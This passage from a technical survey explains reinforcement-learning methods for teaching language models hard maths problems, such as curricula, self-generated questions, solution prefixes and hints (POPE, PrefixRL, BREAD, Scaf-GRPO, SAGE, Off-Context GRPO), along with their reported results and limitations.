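The simplest way to get easier tasks is to use a dataset that already covers a range of difficulty. A trainer can estimate each problem's difficulty from the starting model's success rate and present the problems from easiest to hardest, which is called a *curriculum*. Prakash and Buvanesh cite Reasoning Gym, a collection of adjustable reasoning tasks where training from easy to hard sped up learning. They also cite SEC, which chooses problems during training based on how much the model is learning from them. Both methods assume that the model has some initial ability.

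The best schedule can differ between datasets. After preliminary tests, Sundaram and colleagues chose different schedules for two sets of competition problems. For MATH, they trained on easier problems for 64 steps before switching to hard ones, while for HARP they mixed the two throughout.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, continuously adjusts which statements it tries to prove during training. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system chooses from about 80 million statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The system gives high priority to new statements and those with a mixture of recent successes and failures, and lower priority to statements it keeps failing to prove or proves every time. Failures also increase the amount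 of search allowed on the next attempt, so the system searches more for proofs of hard statements before giving them less attention.

If a dataset has no suitable easier problems, a trainer can change the form of the hard ones. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) turns them into multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions and reports that the learning transfers to the original open-ended versions. The underlying problem stays the same, so both versions should require many of the same skills. But multiple-choice questions let the model earn rewards by guessing.

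A stronger model can also make problems easier. In Zhu and Han's method, the teacher writes a solution to the original problem, and the student sees part of it as a hint. AlphaProof and SOAR (Sundaram and colleagues) generate new problems instead.

### Problems that a model writes for itself

SOAR is meant for cases in which the trainer has only hard problems. It uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes sets of 64 questions with answers. The student trains on one set for ten updates and then attempts 64 of the real hard problems. The teacher's reward for a set $X$ is the resulting change in accuracy:

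$$R(X) = \text{Acc}(\text{student after training on } X) - \text{Acc}(\text{student before}).$$

The teacher never sees the hard problems and learns about them only through this reward. After each trial, the student returns to its earlier state. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the best trained student becomes the new starting point and the trainer saves the questions that produced it. An improvement of 0.01 on 64 problems is less than one extra correct answer, so Sundaram and colleagues average the reward over several separate training runs of the student.

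They then trained fresh students on the saved questions together with the hard problems. On the held-out MATH problems, pass@32 was 9.3 points higher than after training on hard problems alone, about 75% of the gain from adding the full MATH training set. On HARP, the gain was 4.2 points. Training on the hard problems alone with 128 rollouts per group instead of 32 added only 2.8 points on MATH, despite using four times as much computing power. The questions also helped on hard problems from OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the teacher. Questions written for MATH raised pass@32 by about six points, and those written for HARP raised it by about three.

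The teacher's answers were often wrong. Sundaram and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the saved questions, and it rated 63% as well posed but only 32.8% as having a fully correct solution. A teacher rewarded for moderately difficult questions, regardless of progress on the hard problems, wrote correct solutions 55% of the time, but its questions helped less. One of three such teachers led to little or no progress.

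Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure matters more than whether its answer is correct. The comparison doesn't isolate correctness, though, because the questions from the moderate-difficulty teachers were also much less varied, scoring 10.8 on a measure of the number of distinct concepts in a set, compared with 28.3 for the saved questions. Training on wrong answers still rewards the student for reproducing mistakes, and it is unclear how much better the saved questions would have worked with correct answers.

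Teaching ability and solving ability were largely separate. The trained teacher was no better at the hard problems than the original model. Questions from an untrained teacher sometimes worked well too, but less reliably. SOAR takes a lot of compute because each reward requires training several students. It also has little advantage if ordinary problems are available, since the questions from the HARP run worked only as well as 128 randomly chosen MATH problems. All the experiments used a single 3B model.

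### Variants of one target theorem

AlphaProof builds a separate training set around each theorem it cannot prove by ordinary search. Hubert and colleagues gave Gemini, Google's language model, examples from a collection of 791 pairs of problems and variants. Gemini wrote simpler cases, generalizations, possible intermediate results and analogous statements. A program produced further variants by changing the assumptions or the conclusion. The most promising variants became starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, which produced hundreds of thousands of distinct statements for each theorem.

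The system then trains on the target and its variants together. The network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs, so an unproved target contributes nothing to the updates, but its easier variants can. Unlike the questions in SOAR, the variants don't need an answer key, since Lean checks whatever proof the system finds. Even a false variant can be useful, because the system also tries to disprove statements. This training stops once the system proves the target.

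Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They measured the amount of computation by time on a TPU, Google's specialized processor.

| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
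| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solved many problems that 12 hours of search had not, but the longest runs used 1,000 times as much computing power. Between two minutes and 12 hours, search gained about 4.1 percentage points on the Olympiad problems for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, search alone would have reached about 56% at 500 TPU-days, close to the 58.3% from training on variants. Search might well have levelled off before then, but only a test with equal computing power would show how much of the gain came from the variants.

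At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of training on variants of that problem. One was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems.

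## Starting the model partway through a known solution

Many problems that a model almost never solves have written solutions. A trainer can show the model the beginning of a solution, called the *prefix*, and let it write the rest. The verifier checks the final answer as usual. The trainer updates the model only on the text the model wrote, so it can still use GRPO and doesn't teach the model to copy the prefix.

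Suppose the only way to solve a counting problem starts with an unusual substitution. The policy finds the substitution in 0.5% of attempts and then reaches the right answer 20% of the time. Its success rate is 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.001, so a group of eight rollouts has a 0.8% chance of containing both a success and a failure. If the trainer supplies the solution up to and including the substitution, the success rate becomes 0.2, and the chance of a mixed group rises to

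$$1 - 0.8^8 - 0.2^8 \approx 83\%.$$

The average number of rollouts needed for one success falls from 1,000 to five, because the written solution starts the policy at a point it would reach by itself only once in 200 attempts. Branching from the policy's own partial attempts, as VinePPO does, brings no such gain on average.

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar jumps on real problems. They gave a model prefixes of increasing length on five hard problems. Its accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key step, then rose sharply.

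### How POPE chooses a prefix

POPE (Qu et al.) starts with hard problems that have a solution from a person or another reliable source. Before training the model, the trainer cuts each solution at a few evenly spaced points and has the model try to finish from each one. The trainer keeps the shortest prefix that leads to at least one success, since a longer prefix would contain more of the reasoning and leave the model less to learn.

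When the model fails a problem from every prefix tested, POPE uses a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. This keeps the problem in training, but the guided rollouts may all fail too.

The guided prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, and an instruction to study the partial solution, identify the steps it already covers, and complete it from where it stops. The model writes the completion as a new response, so it can restate or recheck the supplied steps before going on.

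The training data contains each hard problem twice, once with its prefix and once without, and the prefix stays the same throughout training. The prompts without the prefix give the model a chance to use what it learned with it, and GRPO can reinforce any success.

### Results on hard problems and competitions

Qu and colleagues tested POPE on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using their 256 problems that had gone unsolved in 128 attempts each. The table compares POPE with the untrained model and ordinary GRPO. Every score comes from prompts without a prefix.

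| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 77.29% | 29.06% | 52.99% |
| Hard problems, GRPO | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 81.43% | 31.04% | 63.79% |
| Hard problems, POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% | 82.61% | 37.81% | 67.49% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy, GRPO | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% | 83.79% | 37.03% | 60.07% |
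| Hard and about 1,000 easy, POPE | 13.98% | 36.42% | 62.01% | 84.31% | 40.45% | 70.38% |

When training used only hard problems, POPE's pass@1 on the hard set was two points higher than GRPO's, but its pass@16 was almost ten points higher. Guidance therefore did more to increase the number of problems the model could sometimes solve than to make it solve them reliably. Training without guidance produced most of the gain in pass@1 over the untrained model.

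Guidance made a larger difference when the training data also included easy problems. Adding about 1,000 of them eliminated most of GRPO's gain in pass@1 on the hard set, but reduced POPE's pass@1 only from 15.50% to 13.98%. In the experiment with one easy and one hard problem, guidance reduced the number of rollouts the model needed to learn the hard one.

On the AIME 2025 competition, POPE and GRPO scored almost the same when both used easy problems in training, so the easy problems account for nearly all of the gain over the untrained model. But on HMMT 2025, POPE's pass@16 was about ten points higher than GRPO's with the same easy problems.

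The hard-set scores come from problems that were also in the training data. Guided successes show the model how a problem ends, so it could learn to associate the problem with its answer without learning to derive it. The HMMT gains are better evidence of a more general improvement, although Qu and colleagues give no error margins for any of these figures.

### Why practice with a prefix might carry over

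In ordinary use, the model sees only the problem, so practice with a prefix has to improve its attempts without one. Qu and colleagues explain how it can by describing a solution as a route through intermediate states, some of which are good places to finish from. A model that starts from the problem alone earns no reward unless it both reaches a good state and finishes from it. Practice with a prefix first teaches it to finish from such states, so later it only needs to reach one by itself. When it does and solves the problem, the reward also reinforces the steps that led there.

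Better finishing has a limited effect on its own. In the substitution example, raising the finishing rate from 20% to 90% raises the success rate on the original problem from 0.1% to 0.45%. The average number of rollouts needed for a success drops from 1,000 to about 220, but a group of eight has only a 3.5% chance of containing one. Even perfect finishing would raise the success rate only to 0.5%, because the model finds the substitution in only 0.5% of rollouts.

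The model therefore also has to get better at the beginning of a solution. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models can learn this from guided rollouts because these models often backtrack and check earlier steps. In a guided rollout, the model may return to the start of the problem or rework part of the prefix. It then takes steps that it might also reach without guidance, and the update reinforces those steps.

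To test this explanation, they changed the instruction to tell the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the partial solution. As the explanation predicts, the model solved more problems with guidance than under the original instruction, but less of that improvement transferred to solving problems without guidance, where its pass@32 was lower.

The result also fits a simpler explanation. POPE puts the partial solution in the prompt, so any step the model restates becomes part of its own response, and the update can reinforce it. The model may therefore learn to write the opening steps by repeating them. Qu and colleagues give one example, an inequality problem whose partial solution uses extreme cases. The model trained with the original instruction also considered extreme cases when it had no guidance, whereas the model trained with the changed instruction began by setting all the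 variables equal. One example can't show how often this happens, and changing the instruction doesn't separate the effect of copying from the broader benefit of revisiting earlier states.

### Reusing correct attempts from earlier computation

POPE needs a full solution to each problem, not just an answer key. PrefixRL, the method of Setlur and colleagues, can instead use correct attempts left over from earlier training or use of a model. In their main experiments, they generated these attempts by sampling from the starting model until it had solved every training problem once. They cut each correct attempt at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. This produced 3,000 prompts with prefixes, which they mixed with the 1,000 original problems.

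The problems came from DAPO and another mathematics collection, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for reasoning had failed all of them in 512 attempts. Since it later solved each one at least once, its success rate on each was low but not zero. If the model can never solve a problem, the solution has to come from another source.

Setlur and colleagues include the compute used for the initial search in their comparisons. They estimate that a model with $N$ parameters uses $2ND$ arithmetic operations to generate $D$ tokens and $6ND$ to train on them. Finding a correct solution after $R$ attempts of $D$ tokens each therefore adds $2RND$ operations.

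The search for solutions can take a lot of compute. With 1,000 problems, a success rate of 0.001 and 16,000 tokens per attempt, it generates about 16 billion tokens. At the same length, an ordinary training step with 128 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt generates 16.4 million tokens and also trains on them. By this estimate, the search takes as much compute as 244 such steps, more than half of the 400 steps in the researchers' main runs. This is easier to justify when several training runs can share the solutions, or when earlier work has already produced them.

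Even counting the search, PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the strongest alternative with about half the computation. That alternative fine-tuned the model on the correct attempts before using ordinary reinforcement learning. At the end of training, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original problems was more than 45 points higher with Llama and about 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B. On new problems, where memorized answers to the training problems could not explain the gains, Llama's pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025.

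The prefixes can also come from a different model. Solutions from Qwen helped Llama about as much as Llama's own did, but Llama's solutions helped Qwen less and took more computation to find.

### Learning without the original problem in training

Setlur and colleagues also trained on prefixed problems alone to isolate the effect of prefixes. Accuracy rose first near the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter lengths, and eventually on problems with no prefix. They call this spread *back-generalization*. It was slower when training used only very long prefixes, although the model still improved after 800 steps. When these prefixes came from a different model family, gains on problems with no prefix remained limited after 800 steps.

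Setlur and colleagues argue that learning better endings cannot explain all of this. They trained a model on solution prefixes for a single hard problem and tracked which theorems it mentioned. At first, about 90% of its guided responses used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in many of the prefixes. That share then fell steadily, while mentions of Dirichlet's theorem rose from under 2% of responses. The early parts of the model's unguided attempts changed in the same way, even though it had never trained on the problem without a prefix. Because the model moved away from the approach in the prefixes, it was not simply learning to copy them.

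The disagreement with the POPE explanation is narrower than it sounds. Setlur, an author of both papers, objects to the idea that only the endings change, but both papers suggest that backtracking takes guided rollouts through internal states similar to those in unguided rollouts, and that training in one setting can therefore affect the other.

In a further experiment, the prompt included another problem and its full solution before the problem the model had to solve. The model trained on a problem about when every team in a league can play the same number of games, and the solved problem was about when everyone in a group can have the same number of friends. Both are about networks in which every point has the same number of connections. This training raised pass@4 to 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, while training on the league problem alone reached only 18%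 on the league problem. Adding an unrelated geometry problem to the prompt did not produce similar gains.

Training hardly raised the probability of the friendship solution, which suggests that the model did not memorize its wording. The model could still have learned the final answer. Three problems are also too few to establish how closely related a prefix must be.

### Moving the starting point back

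A *reverse curriculum* starts the model near the end of a known solution and gradually moves the starting point back. Suppose a task needs 30 yes-or-no choices and gives a reward only if all are right. Random guessing succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If the trainer supplies the first 29 choices, the model succeeds half the time and can learn the last one. The trainer can then supply 28, and the model has only one new choice to learn. Setlur and colleagues use a task of this kind to prove that supplying the start of a solution can avoid a search that grows exponentially with the solution's length.

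Starting from states in a demonstration was tried before it was used with language models. Setlur and colleagues cite *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), which applied it to a video game. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) describes R3, a 2024 method that moves a language model's starting point backward along a worked solution. A later method, Prefix-RFT, shortens the prefix on a fixed schedule, using the same length for every problem. But a schedule that suits the average problem can leave some problems too easy and others still impossible.

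*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the starting point separately each time the model fails a problem. It first samples an ordinary group of eight rollouts and uses the group if any rollout succeeds. If all eight fail, it divides an expert solution into ten parts and tries the first half as a prefix. It then lengthens the prefix if all the new rollouts fail, shortens it if all succeed, and stops when some succeed and others fail. As the model improves, it needs prefixes less often.

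Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a problem whose solution has several independent steps. If the model completes each of ten steps half the time, it solves the full problem in about 0.1% of attempts. If it is given the first eight steps, it succeeds 25% of the time. It can then learn the later steps before trying the whole problem.

They took 500 questions that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had failed three times each, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. BREAD steadily improved accuracy on the test questions, while ordinary GRPO and fine-tuning on the solutions made little difference. But three failures are a much weaker test of difficulty than the 128 that Qu and colleagues required.

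BREAD's results on the ordinary datasets depended on the model and the problems. With the 3B model, it reached 64.7% on NuminaMath-CoT, compared with 47.5% for GRPO and 53.7% for fine-tuning followed by GRPO. But on MATH it scored 84.3%, about the same as the 84.6% from fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

### Keeping the success rate near one half

Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, continually adjusts the prefixes so that about half of the rollouts succeed. A GRPO update without division by the standard deviation is strongest when the success rate is $p = 0.5$. A fixed prefix may start near that point, but every rollout may succeed as the model improves.

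The trainer first measures how the average success rate changes with prefix length. During training, it adjusts a shared length every ten steps, aiming for a 50% success rate. For example, suppose shortening the prefix from 50% to 46% of the solution lowers the success rate from 62% to 56%. A straight line through those points reaches 50% success at a prefix length of 42%, so the trainer tries that next. Problems that were harder at the start get prefixes longer than the shared length, and easier ones get shorter prefixes. In roughly the last fifth of training, the maximum length falls to zero so that the model trains without a prefix.

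Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 difficult mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table shows pass@1 without a prefix on 1,000 new problems from the same source and on two AIME competitions.

| Training | New problems | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 6.5% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 10.1% |
| PrefixRL, fixed lengths | 36.2% | 13.7% |
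| Prefix-RFT, one shrinking length | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2% | 17.2% |

All the trained models had the same computation budget. AdaPrefix-GRPO could go through the data about twice as often as GRPO because its rollouts started partway through a solution. It also raised pass@16 on the new problems, from 35.1% with GRPO to 56.3%. Its gain in pass@1 over GRPO was 22.2 points for a 0.6B model and 9.2 points for a 4B model.

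The exact target matters less than avoiding the extremes. Targets from 37.5% to 62.5% gave similar accuracy, between 46.5% and 48.2%, while a target of 12.5% gave 41.9%. Keeping prefixes until the end of training gave 44.8%. Adding a final phase without prefixes to the fixed-length method raised its accuracy only to 38.7%, so removing the prefixes does not explain most of the adaptive method's advantage.

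The budget leaves out the initial measurements, which take about 39,000 responses, compared with about 57,000 rollouts in the GRPO run. Since the measurements involve no updates, they would take roughly 17% as much computation as the GRPO run if all responses had the same length. This extra computation is unlikely to explain an 18-point lead, but the result is harder to check because Beliaev, an independent researcher, has not released the training code or the detailed data.

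Qu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that adjusting the prefix is unnecessary for reasoning models because backtracking already exposes them to earlier steps. The two papers use different models, and POPE puts the prefix in the prompt, while Beliaev puts it at the start of the model's response and asks the model to continue. Beliaev compared the adaptive method with PrefixRL, not POPE, so the results don't show which approach is better.

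### How much of the solution to reveal

A high success rate can be misleading if the prefix leaves only a few easy steps. Beliaev notes that 50% success on a short ending may teach the model less than 50% success on a full problem. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off in terms of how closely the solutions used in training resemble correct solutions the model would write by itself.

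In their method, the model continues from the first $t$ tokens of a written solution. If the result is correct, the trainer uses it, and otherwise it uses the written solution. Let $d_t$ be the probability that the model produces a correct continuation different from the written one. Let $S_t$ be the *surprisal* of the remaining written solution, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would write it after the prefix. The distance from the model's own correct solutions is

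$$D_t = \log\frac{p}{\pi(r)} - d_t S_t + (1-d_t)\log(1-d_t),$$

where $p$ is the success rate without a prefix and $\pi(r)$ is the probability that the model writes the entire reference solution $r$. This distance is a *KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The first term doesn't depend on the prefix, and the last is always between −0.37 and 0. A good prefix therefore makes $d_t S_t$ large.

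Suppose the full solution has a surprisal of 400, spread evenly over its length.

| Prefix | Chance of a new correct ending | Remaining surprisal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 400 | 0.4 |
| First quarter | 0.2 | 300 | 60 |
| First half | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| First nine-tenths | 0.95 | 40 | 38 |

The longest prefix gives the highest success rate, but the half-length prefix gives the largest product. With nine-tenths of the solution supplied, the model replaces too little of the written text with its own. This analysis counts the prefix as part of the solution the model learns from, so it doesn't apply directly to POPE or PrefixRL, which leave the prefix out of the update.

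Estimating the best length separately for every problem would take too many samples. Wang and colleagues instead choose among a few levels of guidance and update each level's probability using results from many problems. They use the method only when every attempt in an ordinary GRPO group fails. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it had the highest overall pass@12 of the methods they compared, at 67.33% for Qwen3-4B and 70.00% for Qwen3-8B. Its average accuracy per attempt was slightly below that of the best competing method.

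No prefix length helps if the model cannot follow the solution. Beliaev's model failed some problems in all 16 attempts before training, and after training it solved only about 22% of them at pass@16 without a prefix. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small model may fail even when given an expert's full solution, and suggest having the expert write a simpler one. Qu and colleagues add that some problems require knowledge the model lacks, and that the model may then have to train on the solution itself.

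## Giving hints and then removing them

A *hint* is advice in the prompt, such as a useful concept, a plan or a strategy, that the model has to turn into a solution itself, whereas a solution prefix gives it finished steps to build on. For a counting problem that needs an unusual substitution, a prefix would include the completed substitution, while a hint might only suggest looking for one that makes the terms symmetric. A hint leaves the model more freedom than a prefix does, but the model can also misread or ignore it.

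STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), an early method of this kind, used the strongest possible hint, the answer itself. When the model failed a problem, the trainer showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, a step called *rationalization*. If the reasoning reached the answer, the trainer removed the answer from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning as if the model had produced it unaided. Checking the final answer filters out little bad reasoning here, because a model that has been shown the answer 412 can end almost any argument with 412. Later methods therefore begin with hints about how to solve the problem.

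### From abstract hints to concrete ones

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) withholds all hints until learning without them has stalled. Many failures disappear during the first 15% or so of training, when the model gets no hints, some of them because it learns the expected answer format. The trainer tracks how quickly the model is solving problems that previously earned no reward. Once that rate levels off, the problems the model still fails become candidates for hints.

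DeepSeek-R1 writes the hints in advance from a reference solution. Each problem gets four hints about the knowledge it requires, four about the plan and four that give concrete steps. When all eight rollouts fail, the trainer adds the first knowledge hint to the prompt and samples one new response. It continues through the 12 hints, from abstract to concrete, until a response is correct. That response replaces a randomly chosen failed rollout, so the group contains one success to learn from. If all 12 attempts fail, the problem produces no update.

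The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 mathematics problems. About half of those selected had gone unsolved in eight attempts. Across five models with 1.5 to seven billion parameters, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 2.7 to 5.7 points higher than with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the most, from 45.2% to 50.9%. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, or four more problems out of 30. The model answered each problem once.

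Giving hints from the start lowered that model's average to about 46%, barely better than GRPO. Revealing all four hints of a category at once gave 47.7%, and using only the concrete steps gave 48.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model comes to rely on help that arrives too early or reveals too much.

Some of the gain may come from extra sampling, however. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time without help has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 more attempts, even if every hint is useless. Isolating the effect of the hints would require comparison with a GRPO run that makes the same number of additional attempts on failed problems without hints.

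### Hints that the model writes itself

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a method in which the policy writes its own hints, so no stronger model is needed. When a group contains no correct rollout, the policy reads the reference solution and writes a short plan that describes the procedure. The trainer adds the plan to the prompt and samples a new group. If that group also fails, the policy writes a more informative plan, up to a third level. Because the current policy writes the plans, they change as it improves.

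All rollouts in a SAGE group share the same prompt, whereas a Scaf-GRPO group mixes one hinted success with unhinted failures. Liao and colleagues object that this mixture makes the meaning of the group average unclear. During the update, the success also raises probabilities only under the hinted prompt, while the failures lower them under the original one, so the model's direct training on the original prompt consists entirely of penalties.

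Liao and colleagues trained three models on 15,000 problems from OpenR1-Math, without selecting them by difficulty. They also ran Scaf-GRPO on the same problems, with hints from GPT-5.2. The table shows average accuracy without hints on six mathematics benchmarks. SAGE-Light is a version that uses less compute by choosing one hint level for each problem based on the previous pass through the data.

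| Model | GRPO | Scaf-GRPO | SAGE-Light | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.1% | 41.0% | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.7% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 70.0% |

SAGE helped most with the model that failed to solve the most problems. With GRPO, the Llama model produced no correct rollouts for 40.2% of the problems during training, and SAGE reduced this share to 30.0%. For Qwen3, the share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%.

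The gains of 1.2 to 2.0 points over GRPO are small for the extra computation. Training Qwen2.5-7B for the same number of steps took 2.3 times as long with SAGE as with GRPO, and 1.2 times as long with SAGE-Light.

Scaf-GRPO's advantage over GRPO disappeared in this test. The choice of training problems cannot fully explain this, because Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the full DeepScaleR set and still found a gain of about 4.5 points on five benchmarks. The two tests also used different models, hint writers and numbers of training steps. The size of the original gains remains uncertain until someone repeats that experiment.

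Liao and colleagues tested who should write the hints by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 4,500 problems that had never yielded a correct rollout in earlier training. Hint plans from the current policy worked better than those from the untrained policy or a stronger model. Variety explains only part of the advantage. Preparing ten different plans per problem before training improved accuracy by 0.9 points over preparing one, but using plans from the current policy raised it another two points. A plan that helped the untrained model may reveal too much once the model needs less help.

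### The hinted prompt or the bare prompt

After the model writes a solution with a hint in its prompt, the trainer must choose which prompt to use in the update. The update can make the solution more likely given both the problem and the hint, or given the problem alone (the *bare prompt*).

GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. For a problem $x$, a hint $h$ and a token $y_t$ that follows the text $y_{<t}$, the two choices are

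$$\rho_t^{\text{hinted}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})}, \qquad \rho_t^{\text{bare}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the rollout.

Scaf-GRPO and SAGE use the hinted ratio. It starts at exactly 1 and changes only as the policy changes, so training is on-policy and stable. But what the model learns with hints may not carry over to problems without them.

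*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta et al., 2026) shows how training with hints can fail. Suppose the model can choose between a shortcut that always works with the hint and never without it, and a sound method that works 30% of the time either way. Training with the hint favours the shortcut, so the model ends up solving every problem in training but none once the hint is removed.

The bare ratio targets the right objective but compares probabilities under two different prompts. If the first word of an unusual substitution has a probability of 0.9 with the hint and 0.005 without it, its ratio is 0.006 before any training. The ratios multiply over a whole response, so if each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the hint, the product is about 0.00004. The ratio can also be far above 1. GRPO's clipping rule doesn't limit such ratios in a failed rollout, because it allows large penalties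 on tokens that have become more likely. A few tokens or responses can therefore dominate an update.

The trainer could avoid these extremes by leaving the hint out of both the numerator and denominator of the ratio, as if the model had written the solution unaided. But this gives full weight to text the model would almost never write without help. When Agrawal and colleagues tried it, the updates spiked in size and the reward collapsed. When Liao and colleagues sampled with hints but trained on the prompt without them, average accuracy in their test on very hard problems was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% for SAGE.

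### Correcting for the missing hint

Off-Context GRPO uses the bare ratio as a correction. Let $p$ be the success rate on the bare prompt and $q$ the rate with guidance. Agrawal and colleagues show that applying the correction to a whole response multiplies the credit for successes by $p/q$ on average, and the penalty for failures by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. If $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.5$, successes keep an average of 0.2% of their credit and penalties for failures roughly double. The correction removes most of the credit from successes that copy the guidance, but not from those the model could have written unaided.

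The exact correction makes guidance less useful on the hardest problems. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, averaged over many rollouts, it gives the same update as sampling without guidance. As with pass@k training, that update vanishes when the model cannot solve the problem alone. Guidance replaces a rare, large update with frequent small ones, which makes the updates less erratic but no stronger on average.

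In practice, Off-Context GRPO applies the ratio to each token separately, so this proof doesn't strictly cover it. Once the model has written the substitution, the steps after it may be almost as likely without the hint as with it, so they keep nearly full credit, while the words that introduce the substitution keep almost none. The model can therefore learn to finish the solution more easily than to start it.

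The ratio also becomes more extreme as the guidance gets longer. If each token of guidance can shift the log-probability of the next word by at most $\eta$, then $n$ tokens can change the ratio by a factor of up to $e^{n\eta}$. At $\eta = 0.01$, that factor is 2.7 for 100 tokens and 148 for 500. Agrawal and colleagues therefore use the shortest guidance that produces a success in eight attempts.

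Their main experiments used solution prefixes as guidance, so they tested the correction but not hints in the narrower sense. For each Qwen2.5 model, they took problems from the MATH training set that the model had failed in all 64 attempts (595 problems for the 7B model). The table shows average pass@1 on three other problem sets. They implemented the earlier prefix methods themselves.

| Training | 7B model | 3B model | 1.5B model |
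|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| PrefixRL | 28.4% | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| BREAD | 29.5% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| POPE | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |

The correction scored highest at every model size, beating POPE, which trains under the guided prompt, by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Agrawal and colleagues argue that small models have more trouble applying what they learn with guidance once it is removed. PrefixRL and BREAD did score below GRPO on the two smaller models, but POPE did not, and the results for those models come from single runs.

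On the hard training problems themselves, POPE had a higher pass@1, with 6.8% against 6.2% for the 7B model and 6.1% against 1.3% for the 3B model. This would be expected if the correction removes most of the credit for solutions the model could not have found alone. The correction also did not clearly increase the range of problems solved. At pass@16 on the other collections, the two methods tied at 51.4% for the 7B model, and POPE was about a point ahead for the 1.5B model.

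Zhang and colleagues chose the hinted ratio because they found that the bare ratio destabilizes training, while Agrawal and colleagues found that the bare ratio prevents a collapse. Both findings can be right, because Zhang and colleagues compared the bare ratio with the hinted ratio, and Agrawal and colleagues compared it with no correction at all. The runs in *Off-Context GRPO* were also short, at roughly 150 updates, and changed only a small set of added parameters.

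Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, handle the problem differently. Their hints are instructions to use a particular strategy. They compute one correction for the whole response,

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, h)},$$

and limit how far it can go in either direction. They then apply GRPO's usual ratio under the bare prompt. With a lower limit of 0.1, for example, the 200-token response above would get a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.00004. This biases the update towards hinted solutions, but it lets them have some effect.

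They also add a small update under the hinted prompt, meant to keep the strategy instructions effective. During training, some of these instructions stop changing what the model does before it has started using the strategies unprompted.

### When training favours solving with hints

Hints that help at first can hold the model back later. *Teach to Learn* (September 2026), which studies a model trained on both ordinary and hinted rollouts, calls this *hinted reward shift*. A problem the model fails without a hint provides no signal, but it may keep providing signal with one, so hinted rollouts can take up a large share of the training signal.

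In tests on Qwen3-8B, the advantages of hinted rollouts stayed at least as large as those of ordinary rollouts. The updates from the two kinds of rollout were often nearly perpendicular, which means that improving one did little for the other. This is weak evidence by itself, since updates from different batches of text are often nearly perpendicular in a model with billions of parameters. In a more direct test, with more hints for each failed problem, accuracy without hints rose faster at first but then declined, while a model given one hint per problem improved more slowly but kept improving.

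The proposed remedy, HATCH, gradually reduces the weight of hinted rollouts, which is a form of *annealing*. Let $n_t$ be the recent share of problems with no correct ordinary rollout and $m_t$ the share with both correct and wrong ones. The trainer multiplies the advantages of hinted rollouts by

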